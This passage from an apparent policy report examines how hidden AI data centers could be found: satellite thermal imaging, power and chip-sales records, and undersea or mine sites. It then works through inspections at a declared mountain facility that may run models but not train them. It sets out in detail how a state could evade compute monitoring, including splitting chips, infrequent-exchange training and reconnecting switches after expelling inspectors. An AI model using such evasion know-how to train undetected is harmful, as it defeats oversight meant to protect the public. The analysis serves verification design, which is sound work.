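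Suppose a country hid 1,000 H100s at each of ten sites. If the chips worked together perfectly, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. If slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their capacity, they would need 12 days. The MIRI draft has two rules meant to prevent this. It treats chips that work together over a network as one group, wherever they are, and it bans research on training methods that would work outside monitored sites. The first rule helps only if inspectors know about the sites. The second would be hard to enforce because a small team could do some of this research on ordinary computers.

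### How small can a data center be and still be found?

A data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is often visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how its researchers estimate a site's power by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images. According to TechSpot, these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Satellites can also photograph the heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The largest such site in the town uses about 700 megawatts (MW), so it is much easier to detect this way than a small AI data center.

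Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the practical limit for detecting data centers by satellite is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide the site. They rely on a test in which a computer program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

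Smaller AI data centers are harder to detect because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

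The next table combines these findings with the time each site would need to exceed two proposed limits. Scher and colleagues proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Visible to satellites if not concealed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually |
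| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Uncertain |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | More than 300 years | Probably not |

With the lower limit, a site that satellites might miss could break the rules in under two weeks. With the higher one, only very large sites could do so within a few months, and those are hard to hide. But the higher limit would also permit much more capable models. If training methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 FLOP would, in a little over six years, match what a run of 10^27 FLOP achieves today. More efficient chips would make matters worse because a site would need less electricity and cooling for the same computing power.

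Electricity records can help find hidden data centers, but a steady demand of 10 MW could also come from a factory, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. Sales records are another source of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each, though many of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary use.

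404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that cloud companies sometimes keep secret which AI developers rent a given site, so finding a data center does not necessarily identify its users. It also quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centers below 100 MW get less attention but could together provide a lot of computing power.

Deliberate concealment makes all of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they thought one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a data center on the seabed with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It would need 150 to 200 MW of electricity and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so well that satellites could not distinguish it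 from natural changes in temperature. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Even then, the hum they picked up could come from a wind farm or a ship.

Repairs would be a much greater problem for the owner. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. To fix many faults in such networks, someone has to unplug, clean or replace a part, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Ships laying the power cable or servicing the pods could also reveal the site. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables required.

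Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better on land, in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians could reach the chips easily, and construction would attract less attention. A mine with its own power supply would not appear in a utility's records. But 10 MW of heat has to leave the mine through air shafts or water, and a thermal camera might detect it there. The openings would also be a weak point in an attack, as the ventilation shafts were at Fordow.

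### Example: a data center that may run models but not train them

A country might declare a data center with 10,000 H100s inside a mountain. An agreement could allow it to run existing models there but not to train new ones or modify old ones. Inspectors could enter every day.

Site-specific rules would first have inspectors check the chips' serial numbers against the register and look for hidden rooms. Meters on the power lines would help detect undeclared chips, since another 1,000 H100s would add about 1 MW to the site's demand. Measuring the heat leaving the mountain could reveal chips running on a concealed power supply.

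Next they would check the network. Engineers could divide the chips into 625 groups of 16, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a large model, and a slow link can carry the questions and answers. Ordinary training across the groups would be impractical because each group would have to share an update about as large as the model itself after every step. For the 140-gigabyte model mentioned earlier, that would take 19 minutes over a link of one gigabit a second. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take three and a half years.

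The division has two weaknesses. First, if a new method required an exchange only once every 500 steps, the transfers would take less than three days. Second, each group could train on its own. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only ten weeks to reach 10^23, the MIRI draft's limit for further training of existing models.

Inspectors would therefore also need to check what the chips were doing. The operator could record every job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on computers they trusted. If 1% of the records were false and all the jobs were the same size, rerunning 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. At this site, 1% of capacity is 100 H100s, which would need about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could finish the checks before then. They would also have to compare the records with the power readings to make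 sure no jobs were missing.

These checks work only if an honest rerun gives matching results and the operator cannot change a record after learning that inspectors have chosen it. Inspectors would also need to see the models and at least some of the users' questions. A company might accept this with privacy safeguards, but an army using the bunker to plan operations probably would not. If the two sides could not agree on a way to check the work without exposing it, the chips would be switched off under the MIRI draft.

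The agreement would also have to account for the possibility that the country expels the inspectors. If the fast switches were stored in the same building, technicians could begin reconnecting the groups at once, and the network, once finished, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Keeping the switches at another monitored site would give other governments more warning. The country might have secretly bought spares, so inspectors would need to track sales of network equipment as well as chips.

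Even perfect checks on training would not make a data center harmless. Xenon from Fordow's centrifuges could never have become bomb material, but an existing AI model might help design a more powerful model. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. They also warned that monitoring inference would become harder as models improved, and models have improved considerably since then.

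A stricter rule would ban AI chips from protected sites. Inspectors could then treat any large group of chips in the mountain as a breach, without working out what the chips were computing. The country could still run its models above ground, but it would have no protected place for the models it most wanted to keep running during a war.
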